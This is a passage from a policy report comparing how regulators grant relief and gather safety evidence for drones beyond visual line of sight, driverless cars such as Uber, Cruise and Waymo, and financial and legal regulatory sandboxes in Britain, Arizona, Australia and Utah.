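The drone industry objects mainly to the burden of repeating the process. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, by the industry's trade association, AUVSI, argues that a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" allowed new uses but made them hard to expand. Applicants also had trouble learning what the FAA wanted. In a 2023 audit summary reposted by UAS Vision, the GAO suggested that clearer requirements would help applicants submit better information. A 2025 executive order directed the FAA to use AI tools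 to speed up its reviews.

Some of the delay was due more to staffing than to evidence. Inside Unmanned Systems' *‘We Owe You a Path’ to Certification and BVLOS Flight* quotes David Boulter, then a senior FAA safety official, as saying that the agency was already producing thousands of pages of regulation a year and that its "pipeline is only so big". The proposed rule on flights beyond visual line of sight ran to more than 700 pages and drew over 3,000 comments, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period to get more comments on right-of-way.

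The FAA treats the waivers as evidence of safety. AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) quotes the agency's statement that waivers and exemptions "have safely enabled numerous BVLOS operations" (flights beyond visual line of sight). The strength of that evidence depends on how many hours the drones flew. If 1,000 waiver holders had each flown ten hours without a collision, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the collision rate at 300 per million flight hours. If each had flown 1,000 hours without a collision, the limit would be three per million. The number of waivers is the same in both cases, so the FAA would need flight hours to tell them apart.

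Companies that have long relied on waivers could also lose some of what they are now allowed to do under the FAA's proposed rule. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* describes existing waivers that allow flights over dense cities with no limit on territory or fleet size, whereas the proposed permits would limit both. Industry experts want the new rule to allow at least as much as the waivers do, and AUVSI wants it to include a way for current waiver holders to transition to the new system. If the FAA decides the stricter limits are right, it will have to impose them on companies that have already built their businesses without them.

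## Driverless cars on public roads

In the United States, one federal agency regulates both drones and the people who fly them, but responsibility for cars is split. States license drivers and decide who may use their roads, while the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for the vehicle, including its brakes, mirrors and airbags. Software that drives a car fits neither category well, because it does a driver's job but is part of the vehicle.

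No federal standard sets how well a car must drive itself, so a company that adds self-driving software to an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals needs no federal exemption. It needs one only if the vehicle's design violates a federal standard, as a van without mirrors would. Most early relief for driverless cars came from states that chose not to write rules for them.

### Arizona's invitation and California's permits

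In August 2015 Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, signed an executive order requiring state agencies to support the testing of self-driving cars. A company needed insurance and a licensed driver to oversee the car, but it did not have to apply for a permit, explain its safety plan or report its crashes.

California has required a permit to test self-driving cars with a safety driver since 2014. In 2018 it added one permit for testing with nobody at the wheel and another for serving the public. Companies now move through these stages in order. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues the permits, and a second agency decides whether the cars may carry paying passengers. Companies testing in California must also report any crash that causes injury or property damage, however slight, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for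 Highway Safety, which insurers fund.

In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit. The California DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber trucked them to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Insurance Journal (2019) describes her death as the first in the United States involving a self-driving vehicle.

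The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, from roughly 350 feet away. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash, so the software left the decision to the human operator. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

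Uber had removed several protections that might have helped. It switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking during self-driving tests. It had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the camera pointed at the operator.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

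The NTSB urged Arizona to require companies to explain in their applications how they would deal with inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate each application before the state issued a permit. Arizona had never asked Uber for a hazard analysis, whereas the FAA had at least required one for SpaceShipTwo before waiving the requirement.

California's permit system might not have prevented the death either, since the state had given Uber a testing permit in March 2017, a year before the crash. The expert review that the NTSB recommended matters more than the permit, because Uber's plan depended on a person watching the road through hours of boredom.

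### Cruise in San Francisco

By 2023 Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, held California's permit to serve the public. That August, state officials let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the Department of Motor Vehicles had Cruise halve its fleet while the department investigated.

On October 2 a human driver hit a woman in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then tried to pull the car over, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

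Cruise met with the DMV the next day. The DMV later said the company's video had ended at the car's first stop and that the agency had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed this. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators over a poor internet connection but had not pointed out the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

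The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing both the danger and the misleading account. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide. In 2024 it paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports and admitted in a separate criminal case that it had filed a false report. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the company, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

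California's permits helped mainly by requiring crash reports and making honesty with the regulator a condition of staying on the road. They also gave the state a quick way to take dangerous cars off the road, but Ducey suspended Uber's testing in Arizona eight days after the Tempe crash without a permit system, while California took 22 days to suspend Cruise.

The stages of testing missed the fault in Cruise's software. A company can pass every stage without its cars encountering the unusual situation that exposes a defect, and nobody had tested what the car would do with a person trapped underneath it. The state also depended on Cruise to explain what its car had done.

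California's permits do not seem to have driven the industry away. Waymo opened its public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020 and reached San Francisco two years later, so Arizona may have attracted testing sooner. By June 2026, however, Waymo had driven about 150 million driverless miles in California and 92 million in Phoenix. The comparison suggests that Waymo considered the permits worth obtaining, but it does not show that permits attract companies, because California is a much larger market.

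### Federal exemptions

Uber, Cruise and Waymo put their software in ordinary cars, so none of them needed a federal exemption for the services described above. A company does need one if it wants to remove the steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any 12-month period, for two years at a time. One way to qualify is to show that the vehicle will be at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard.

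An applicant with no operating record can base its case for an exemption on the purpose of each standard. Mirrors help a human driver see behind the car, so a driverless vehicle with rear-facing sensors may not need them. Engineers can test that claim before the vehicle carries anyone. But the argument is not evidence that the software drives safely, because no standard requires safe driving.

NHTSA granted its first such exemption for a driverless vehicle in February 2020. Nuro, a California company, had built a delivery vehicle with no seats and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. The exemption let Nuro omit mirrors and a conventional windshield and keep the rear camera on while the vehicle moved forward. Nuro applied under an easier test, available to low-emission vehicles, which requires only that the exemption not unreasonably lower safety.

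In return, NHTSA required Nuro to report on how the vehicles and their driving software operated. A company with ordinary cars did not have to send NHTSA comparable reports at the time, so the exemption increased federal oversight of Nuro's software. The exemption produced little evidence because Nuro gave up making its own delivery vehicles and turned to licensing its technology.

General Motors has the best grounds to complain about delay. In early 2022 it asked for an exemption for the Origin, a Cruise vehicle without a steering wheel. It still had no decision by July 2024, when it shelved the project and blamed regulatory uncertainty.

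In 2025 NHTSA promised to decide exemption applications in months instead of years. It also began offering American-built vehicles a simpler exemption for research and demonstrations, which had been limited to imports. Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary whose vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, received the first of these exemptions for American-built vehicles in August 2025. Zoox had earlier certified that its vehicle met the federal standards, and NHTSA closed an investigation of that claim when it granted the exemption. Zoox still needed another exemption to charge for rides.

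The House passed a bill in 2017 to raise the limit in stages to 100,000 vehicles a year, but the Senate never voted on its own version. In early 2026 members of the House proposed a limit of 90,000.

The current limit of 2,500 vehicles restricts a company's business more than its ability to learn how safe its cars are. If each robotaxi drove 50,000 miles a year, 2,500 of them would cover 125 million miles a year. By the RAND calculations described earlier, that is more than enough to detect a 20% improvement in the crash rate, and most of the distance needed to detect the same improvement in the injury rate. It would be reasonable to require a company that wants to exempt tens of thousands of vehicles to publish results from its first 2,500.

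### Crash reports without mileage

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated system was driving within 30 seconds of impact. The order also covers driver-assistance systems that a person must supervise (Espeland 2026, *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*).

At first, companies operating driverless cars had to report almost any physical contact. One report described a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 reports from 2021 through 2024 described only 977 separate incidents, partly because General Motors and Cruise each reported the same crashes. After removing incidents that were not really crashes, happened off public roads or occurred when the software wasn't driving, they had 736 left that they could assess. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of those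 to the police.

An amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025, set a minimum level of property damage for reporting crashes, close to the threshold for police reports. This makes driverless crashes easier to compare with human ones, but it also excludes some minor collisions that could have given early warning of a problem.

The order still does not require companies to report how far they drive. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Voluntary disclosure also skews the published data toward safer companies, since those with poor crash rates have a reason to keep their mileage private. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require monthly mileage for each location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised driving.

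Israel requires companies to report more than the American order does. Cahane and Sierra (2025), in *Nascent regulatory sandbox frameworks for AI in Israel*, describe a 2022 law under which companies get three-year trial permits that they can extend to a total of nine years. Companies must report any event that was likely to affect safety, including a traffic violation. Under the American order, a company does not have to report that its robotaxi drove past a stopped school bus if it hit no one. The Israeli government also publishes the number of vehicles, their approved areas and their severe incidents.

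### How Waymo compares with human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the latest peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the federal reports and calculated a human baseline from police-reported crashes and mileage in the same places, on the same types of road. Because people often don't report minor crashes, the researchers looked at crashes that caused an injury, a serious injury or an airbag deployment. Waymo's rate was significantly lower than the human rate for all three. Its rate of crashes causing an injury was not significantly higher than the human rate for any of the 11 types of crash examined.

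Teoh and colleagues independently checked Waymo's crash rate, though they relied on the company's mileage figures. They compared Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would have reported with crashes that human drivers did report. Waymo had 64 such crashes in 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, while human drivers had 4.06 per million. IIHS has submitted the study to a journal.

| Source | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
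|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Intersection, with injury | 96% lower | 87% to 99% lower |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Intersection, with airbag deployment | 91% lower | 76% to 98% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Reportable to police | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | With injury | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |
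| Waymo | 271.3 million | With injury | 82% lower | About 79% to 85% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | With serious injury or death | 95% lower | About 85% to 99% lower |

The last two rows come from Waymo's website and run through June 2026. Their confidence intervals are rough, calculated from the crash counts as if the human rate were exact.

The baseline injury crash rates used for human drivers in San Francisco differ by a factor of five. Waymo uses 6.71 crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injuries and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars do most of their driving. Teoh and colleagues count police reports across the whole urban area. Either choice is defensible. Waymo's own rate in the city is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, about half the lower baseline, even though it includes minor injuries that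 would never be reported to the police.

Another criticism is that robotaxis often drive without passengers, so there are fewer people in them to hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the share of crashes that injured someone, using driverless crashes from several companies. The share was 28% for driverless cars and 66% for human-driven ones, but 44% for driverless cars with people inside. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that it has 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deploys in any vehicle. This is a good answer because airbag deployment indicates the force of a crash, not how many people were exposed to it.

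The companies also write their own crash reports. Jang had an AI model read the descriptions and classify which vehicle had hit the other. The recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's classification matched in only seven of them. The wording of the descriptions seems to favor the companies. Driverless cars still did well when Jang relied on the recorded contact points instead. In the more serious rear-end crashes, they hit another vehicle about once for every eight times that one hit them, whereas human drivers hit and are hit equally often.

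Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be a tougher baseline, but nobody records how many miles they drive. The average driver is the more useful comparison for deciding whether robotaxis should replace the traffic now on the road.

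### Whether the mileage supports a claim about deaths

RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to that total, but RAND's figure applies only if nobody dies, and its baseline is a national fatality rate that includes freeway driving. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

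Teoh and colleagues report that human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on city streets where Waymo operated, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have been in about one fatal crash during the 50 million miles of their study. It was in none, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of the same result.

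At the human rate, a fleet would be in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo lists about three crashes involving serious injury or death and does not separate the two. In 2025 at least two people died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, although the Waymo did not start either crash. A fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If all three crashes Waymo lists were fatal, the relevant probability would be that of three or fewer, which is 15%.

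Driverless cars have not yet driven enough miles to support a firm claim about deaths. But the large reduction in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, and another year or two of driving could settle the question for city streets.

### School buses, closed freeways and recalls

Waymo's cars have broken traffic rules in ways that a crash rate does not measure. In Atlanta and Austin, they drove past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026). Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA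 opened a recall query*.

The NTSB is also investigating a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

Waymo had similar trouble on freeways. In June 2026 it recalled more than 3,800 cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). On November 5 three Waymos entered a closed section of Highway 101 near San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

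The DMV barred Waymo from California freeways on November 11, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that late that month Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning police hand signals.

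Waymo's published comparisons cover 271.3 million miles, all on surface streets, so its good record did not apply to freeways, where this problem appeared.

California handled this better than it had handled Cruise. The DMV acted within six days, before anyone got hurt, and restricted only the part of the service that had gone wrong. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems. A regulator can do this only if it can withdraw part of the permission it granted, and if it hears about dangerous driving that did not end in a crash. A widely shared video helped bring one of these incidents to light, but regulators cannot depend on such videos.

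The failed repairs also make past mileage harder to use as evidence of safety, because Waymo's total combines miles driven by many versions of its software. Waymo tests each release before using it on the road, but its school-bus fix evidently passed those tests and still failed on the road.

### Why Waymo's record does not cover other companies

Driverless cars from different companies use different software, sensors and remote staff, and they drive in different places. Cruise and Waymo held the same kinds of California permit and got permission to expand in San Francisco on the same day. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023. Cruise would have had to drive about 30 million miles that year, before it stopped in October, for those 38 crashes to match Waymo's rate. Waymo, with a growing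 service in three cities, drove about 39 million miles in all of 2024. Cruise probably drove far less than 30 million miles, so its crash rate was probably considerably higher than Waymo's.

Statistics about "driverless cars" in general can hide this difference. Waymo's federal crash reports list no driver or operator for a driverless car, while Cruise's listed a remote one. Jang found 456 crashes with no listed operator from 2021 through 2024, 455 of them Waymo's. A researcher who counted only those crashes could easily present Waymo's results as the whole industry's.

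Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin the two rates were about equal, but Waymo had driven too little there for a reliable estimate. Teoh and colleagues warn that the results may not hold in new locations or for other companies.

Waymo's results are evidence that driving software can be safer than human drivers, and a newcomer can use Waymo's methods for measuring safety, but neither shows whether the newcomer's own cars are safer than human drivers. A state that wants to relax its rules for a second company needs that company's own mileage and crash data. Most of the industry does not yet publish the two together, despite NHTSA's order and competition.

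## Sandboxes for financial and legal services

In 2016, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, opened a program for new financial products that resembles California's staged permits for driverless cars. A firm could sell an untried product to a small number of real customers for a few months, under supervision, before deciding whether to offer it to everyone. Other governments soon copied the program, which is called a regulatory sandbox. *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes* (Nabil, 2024) reports that by November 2020 a World Bank study had found 73 sandboxes that 57 jurisdictions had created or announced.

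The programs differ in what they measure, and few of them count harm to customers.

### How the British sandbox works

Before 2016, a British financial start-up had to pay for an application and become authorized before it could test demand for its product. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), a feasibility paper for the Treasury, argued that uncertainty about regulation also delayed new products and lowered investors' valuations of young firms. Its figures for these effects came from medical technology and drug development, not finance.

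A sandbox test goes roughly as follows.

1. The firm applies with a plan that sets out what it wants to learn and how it will judge the result.
2. The FCA checks the application against five entry tests.
3. A case officer agrees on terms with the firm, including the number and type of customers, the reports it must make and the protection its customers will get.
4. If the product involves a regulated activity, the firm obtains a restricted authorization, which is a license to do only what the test requires.
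5. The firm sells the product to real customers while the FCA monitors it.
6. The firm submits a final report and decides whether to launch. If it wants to launch, it asks the FCA to lift the restrictions.

At first the FCA accepted firms in groups, with two six-month test periods a year. That system ended in 2021, according to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox accepted firms*, and firms can now apply at any time.

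The FCA assesses whether a product falls within its remit, is really new, and could benefit consumers, and whether the firm is ready to test it and needs the sandbox at all. Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, a firm has a weaker case for needing the sandbox if it already has plenty of compliance staff or if its business fits the existing rules easily. A product that would help people get around their regulatory or tax obligations also counts against the applicant.

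Most applicants to the FCA's sandbox do not get in. In response to a freedom of information request, the FCA (2026) listed 629 applications and 172 acceptances from 2016 through 2023. In the year to March 2026, it received 142 applications and accepted 14, though some applications may still have been awaiting a decision. The sandbox has accepted about 200 firms over ten years.

Restricted authorization is the sandbox tool the FCA has used most. According to the FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), a sandbox firm must still meet the same basic conditions as any other applicant, but the FCA applies these conditions in proportion to the size of the test. By 2019, 41 firms had obtained a restricted authorization or a change to an existing one. Others could not meet the conditions even on a small scale. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance needed an insurer's capital,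 so they acted as intermediaries instead, and established insurers carried the risk. In a survey of participants reported in Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?*, most found the authorization process daunting.

The FCA rarely waived rules outright. It may waive one of its own rules only if the rule would be unduly burdensome or would not achieve its purpose, and only if the waiver would not harm the FCA's objectives. It cannot waive national or international law. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), which covers the first year, mentions waivers only in a footnote listing the available tools. The FCA's current guide for applicants, *Regulatory Sandbox*, warns that the program "is not regulatory exempt".

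Most firms got a more limited license and a lot of advice. If neither guidance nor a waiver is enough, the FCA can issue a no-action letter that lasts only as long as the test. More often it gives an "informal steer", a quick view of how the rules might apply, which the firm follows at its own risk. By 2019 the FCA had given 149 of these across all its programs for new firms.

### Protecting the customers

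In 2015 the FCA considered several ways to protect people who bought products being tested. It could have relied on informed consent, as Congress did for space tourists, but it worried that less sophisticated customers might not understand that their rights were limited. Cautious customers might also stay away, which would distort the results. The FCA chose to set safeguards case by case.

One firm promised customers an interest-free loan of 95% of their house's value if it didn't sell the house within 90 days. The FCA made the firm hold extra capital in case the houses didn't sell. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. In most tests of automated financial advice, a qualified adviser had to check the software's recommendations.

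This last safeguard protects customers but somewhat weakens the evidence about the software, because a test in which an adviser checks every recommendation measures how the software and the adviser perform together. Test drives with an attentive safety driver have the same limitation. The firm can still measure how often the software is wrong, provided it records every correction.

Every firm also needs an exit plan, so that it can stop the test at any point without leaving customers stranded. One firm used its plan in the first year because too few people wanted the product. Customers can still complain to the financial ombudsman and claim from the national compensation scheme where these normally apply. But if the FCA has waived a rule, a customer can no longer claim compensation just because the firm did not follow it, and has to show some other fault, such as negligence.

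### Whether firms and customers did better

The FCA had accepted 50 firms into its sandbox by October 2017, and 41 of them had tested or were testing. The other nine never started, in some cases because they could not find a partner. About 90% of the firms in the first group that finished a test were moving toward a wider launch.

Some tests produced evidence of how well the products worked. A firm that sent money from Britain to South Africa through a digital currency completed every transfer within an hour, at a price 5% to 50% below the best alternative. The bank HSBC tested a savings app with the start-up Pariti, and customers who used it saved about 20% more than similar customers who did not.

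There is much less evidence on consumer protection. As signs of success, the FCA reported that every test had followed its standard safeguards, that it had designed extra ones for particular firms, and that one exit plan had worked. These describe precautions but do not show how many customers lost money or how many complained.

Two years after the first 24 firms entered the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sandbox, 76% of them were still active in the UK, compared with 57% of the applicants the FCA had turned down. The FCA acknowledges that it cannot show its support caused better outcomes. It picks firms with sound plans and enough resources, and such firms should survive more often anyway. With only 24 firms in one group and about 45 in the other, a gap that large would also turn up by chance more than one time in ten.

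In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli and co-authors, economists associated with the Bank for International Settlements, dealt with the selection problem better by comparing firms that entered the sandbox early with firms that entered later. The FCA eventually chose both groups, so the later entrants are a fairer comparison than rejected applicants.

Suppose two start-ups each raise £1 million a year. One enters the sandbox in 2016 and the other in 2018. In 2017 the early entrant raises £1.5 million and the later one raises £1.3 million. The later one has not yet entered the sandbox, so its £0.3 million increase evidently came from investors becoming more generous to both. Subtracting that from the early entrant's £0.5 million increase leaves £0.2 million as the estimated effect of entering.

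Cornelli and co-authors used this comparison and another with similar firms that never entered the sandbox. They found that entry increased the capital a firm raised by about 15% and its chance of raising any capital by about 50%. The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* brochure quotes the same two figures.

Comparing early and late sandbox entrants is reliable only if the timing of entry is unrelated to a firm's prospects, which is doubtful because readiness is one of the FCA's entry criteria. A start-up with a finished product, a testing plan and partners in place may be about to attract investors whether or not it enters a sandbox. The comparison controls for lasting differences in quality between firms, but not for how far along they were at the time.

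The law professor Hilary Allen points out in *Regulatory Sandboxes* that Cornelli and co-authors do not rule out that the extra funding came from investors treating selection as a "stamp of approval". If that was mainly why firms raised more, some of the money may have moved from firms the FCA rejected to firms it accepted. If the sandbox instead helped firms by settling how the rules applied to them, other governments could get much of the benefit by answering firms' questions faster.

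A study of participants alone cannot measure how much money moved in this way. Hellmann and co-authors therefore studied the wider industry in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (2022), and reported benefits beyond the firms that took part. This is plausible because competitors can learn from a test how a rule applies to a new product.

None of this research measures harm to customers. Cornelli and co-authors say their results do not prove that sandboxes improve welfare overall, because running one costs public money and regulators have other goals, such as protecting consumers. A study of harm would need the number of customers in each test, their losses and complaints, and the same figures for customers of conventional products.

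Even with those figures, most tests would be too small and too short to show much. By the rule of three, a test in which none of 300 customers lost money could not rule out that 1% of customers would lose money. A six-month trial of a pension product would end decades before anyone knew whether the product had served its customers well.

### Programs that few firms used

Arizona opened the first American state sandbox for financial products in 2018. It offered more legal relief than the British program, because a firm could serve up to 10,000 customers for two years without the usual state license. Yet Allen found that in April 2025 the program had only one current participant and 13 former participants.

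A likely reason is that Arizona could relax only its own rules. Firms still had to obey federal law and needed licenses to serve customers in other states. Allen argues that a sandbox in a small jurisdiction is of little use unless it works across borders, but cross-border testing is hard to arrange. An international network of financial regulators tried it in 2020, requiring firms to satisfy the regulators in every country where they wanted to test. Of 38 applications, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. The network has not admitted another group.

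At least 11 American states had started sandboxes by early 2024. Nabil, who favors them, writes that passing a sandbox law is fairly easy but many states have struggled to attract applicants or to turn what they learned into better rules.

In December 2016, Australia introduced an exemption that did not require the securities regulator to choose which firms could take part. An eligible firm could notify the regulator and then offer certain financial services without a license for 12 months. It could serve no more than 100 retail clients, and their total exposure could not exceed A$5 million. Only a handful of firms used the exemption before the government introduced another in 2020 that lasts up to two years and covers more products.

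The Australian limits protected customers but also made the tests less useful. A firm that served all 100 clients without harming any could not rule out a harm rate of 3%. Most investors would also learn little about demand from 100 clients.

The British program attracted far more firms than Arizona's or Australia's, although it waived much less. London's size as a financial center explains part of the difference. But British participants also got a case officer who could explain the rules and guide them to a full license, and many firms may have wanted that more than an exemption. A 2019 report prepared with the United Nations, which Allen cites, supports this view. It found that regulators could answer most of the questions that arise in sandbox tests without live testing, often more cheaply. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for it had significantly underestimated the resources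 needed to run a sandbox.

### The no-action letter to Upstart

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued its first no-action letter in September 2017 to Upstart, an online lender that used software to judge applicants by their education and work history as well as conventional credit data. Such a model might help people with short credit histories, but it might also unintentionally disadvantage some racial groups, which can violate the federal law against discrimination in lending.

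The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's no-action letter to Upstart covered enforcement of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In return, Upstart agreed to send the bureau information about its lending and to compare its model's decisions with those of a conventional model.

The bureau published results in August 2019. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the conventional model would have, and average interest rates on its loans were 16% lower, equivalent to a drop from 20% to about 17%. Approvals roughly doubled for people with credit scores between 620 and 660, who often have trouble borrowing. The bureau also reported no differences by race, sex or age that called for further analysis under the discrimination law.

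This is more than most sandboxes have published about their participants' customers, and it exists because the bureau required the comparison as a condition of relief. However, Upstart supplied the figures, and the conventional model was a simulation rather than a competing lender. Approval rates and prices also don't show how borrowers fared afterward, and a loan benefits someone whom a conventional lender would have refused only if they can repay it.

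In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, tested Upstart's prices by submitting inquiries for hypothetical borrowers who differed only in where they had gone to college. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the method, and a few hypothetical applicants cannot establish an average effect. But the bureau's overall comparison could miss such a problem, since a model can treat large groups similarly on average and still penalize graduates of particular colleges.

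Upstart received a second letter in November 2020, meant to last three years. In April 2022 the company told the bureau that it wanted to add many new variables to its model. Because the letter covered only one version of the model, the bureau would have needed time to review them. Upstart asked to end the letter instead, and the bureau agreed that June.

The bureau let its policy on no-action letters lapse in September 2022, along with a related sandbox program. Nabil attributes this to a lack of interest under the Biden administration. He also doubts that the letters were ever a sandbox, because the bureau did not continuously supervise the firms that received them or use the results to adjust the rules for other firms. In January 2025, shortly before the administration changed, the bureau issued new policies for both kinds of relief.

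### How Utah counted complaints

In August 2020 the Utah Supreme Court, which regulates the state's lawyers, opened a sandbox for legal services. American states generally prevent people who are not lawyers from owning law firms or giving legal advice. Utah's program let approved companies do one or both, so, unlike the British sandbox, it suspended important rules. Some participants helped customers fill out marriage, business or immigration forms. Nabil calls the program the most notable American sandbox and says it had admitted more than 30 entities by 2024.

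The court watched for harm to clients instead of enforcing the usual limits on who may provide a service. It looked for clients who got a poor legal result, lost a right through ignorance or bad advice, or bought a service they did not need. Companies had to report how many services they delivered and what complaints they received. The program published the totals, which came to tens of thousands of services, with well under one complaint of harm per thousand.

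Few other sandboxes have published anything this close to an operating record. The number of services provides a measure of exposure, which the FCA's consumer-protection indicators and the FAA's count of drone waivers lack.

Complaints are a poor measure of harm in legal services because clients often cannot tell that they got bad advice, and a mistake on an immigration form may not cause trouble for years. Suppose a program delivers 50,000 services and receives ten complaints, or one per 5,000. If only one in 20 harmed clients complains, the actual rate of harm is one in 250. Regulators could estimate how much harm goes unreported by having independent lawyers review a random sample of finished work.

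A completed form and months of help with a lawsuit may each count as one service, although the lawsuit offers many more chances to do harm. A company that fills out thousands of simple forms can therefore lower the whole program's rate of harm per service.

There is also no complaint rate for ordinary lawyers to compare against, because state bars record complaints but nobody counts how many services those lawyers deliver. For many of the people Utah hoped to reach, the realistic alternative was no legal help, so a service that makes some mistakes could still leave them better off.

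The court approved the program for two years, then extended it to seven, through August 2027. It later narrowed the program by asking companies to show that they would bring new services to Utahns who lacked legal help, and the number of participants fell sharply. A low complaint rate could not have shown whether companies were reaching these people, since a company can satisfy its clients while serving mainly people who could already afford a lawyer. The court needed information on who the clients were and what they would have done otherwise.

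Utah has since opened a separate sandbox for AI.

### Official approval and competition in laxity

One objection from Allen, the best-known academic critic of sandboxes, is that admission can look like an endorsement. FinanceFeeds' *EU supervisory authorities outline challenges and risks for innovation hubs, regulatory sandboxes* reports that some European regulators had the same worry. In 2022, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told Payactiv, which gives workers early access to their wages, that it was considering ending the company's sandbox approval because Payactiv's public statements had wrongly suggested that the bureau endorsed its products. Payactiv then asked the bureau to end the approval.

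The FCA requires firms to show a likely benefit to consumers before they enter its sandbox, and it reports with approval that its oversight reassures investors. It is therefore hard to expect customers not to find a firm's place in the sandbox reassuring too.

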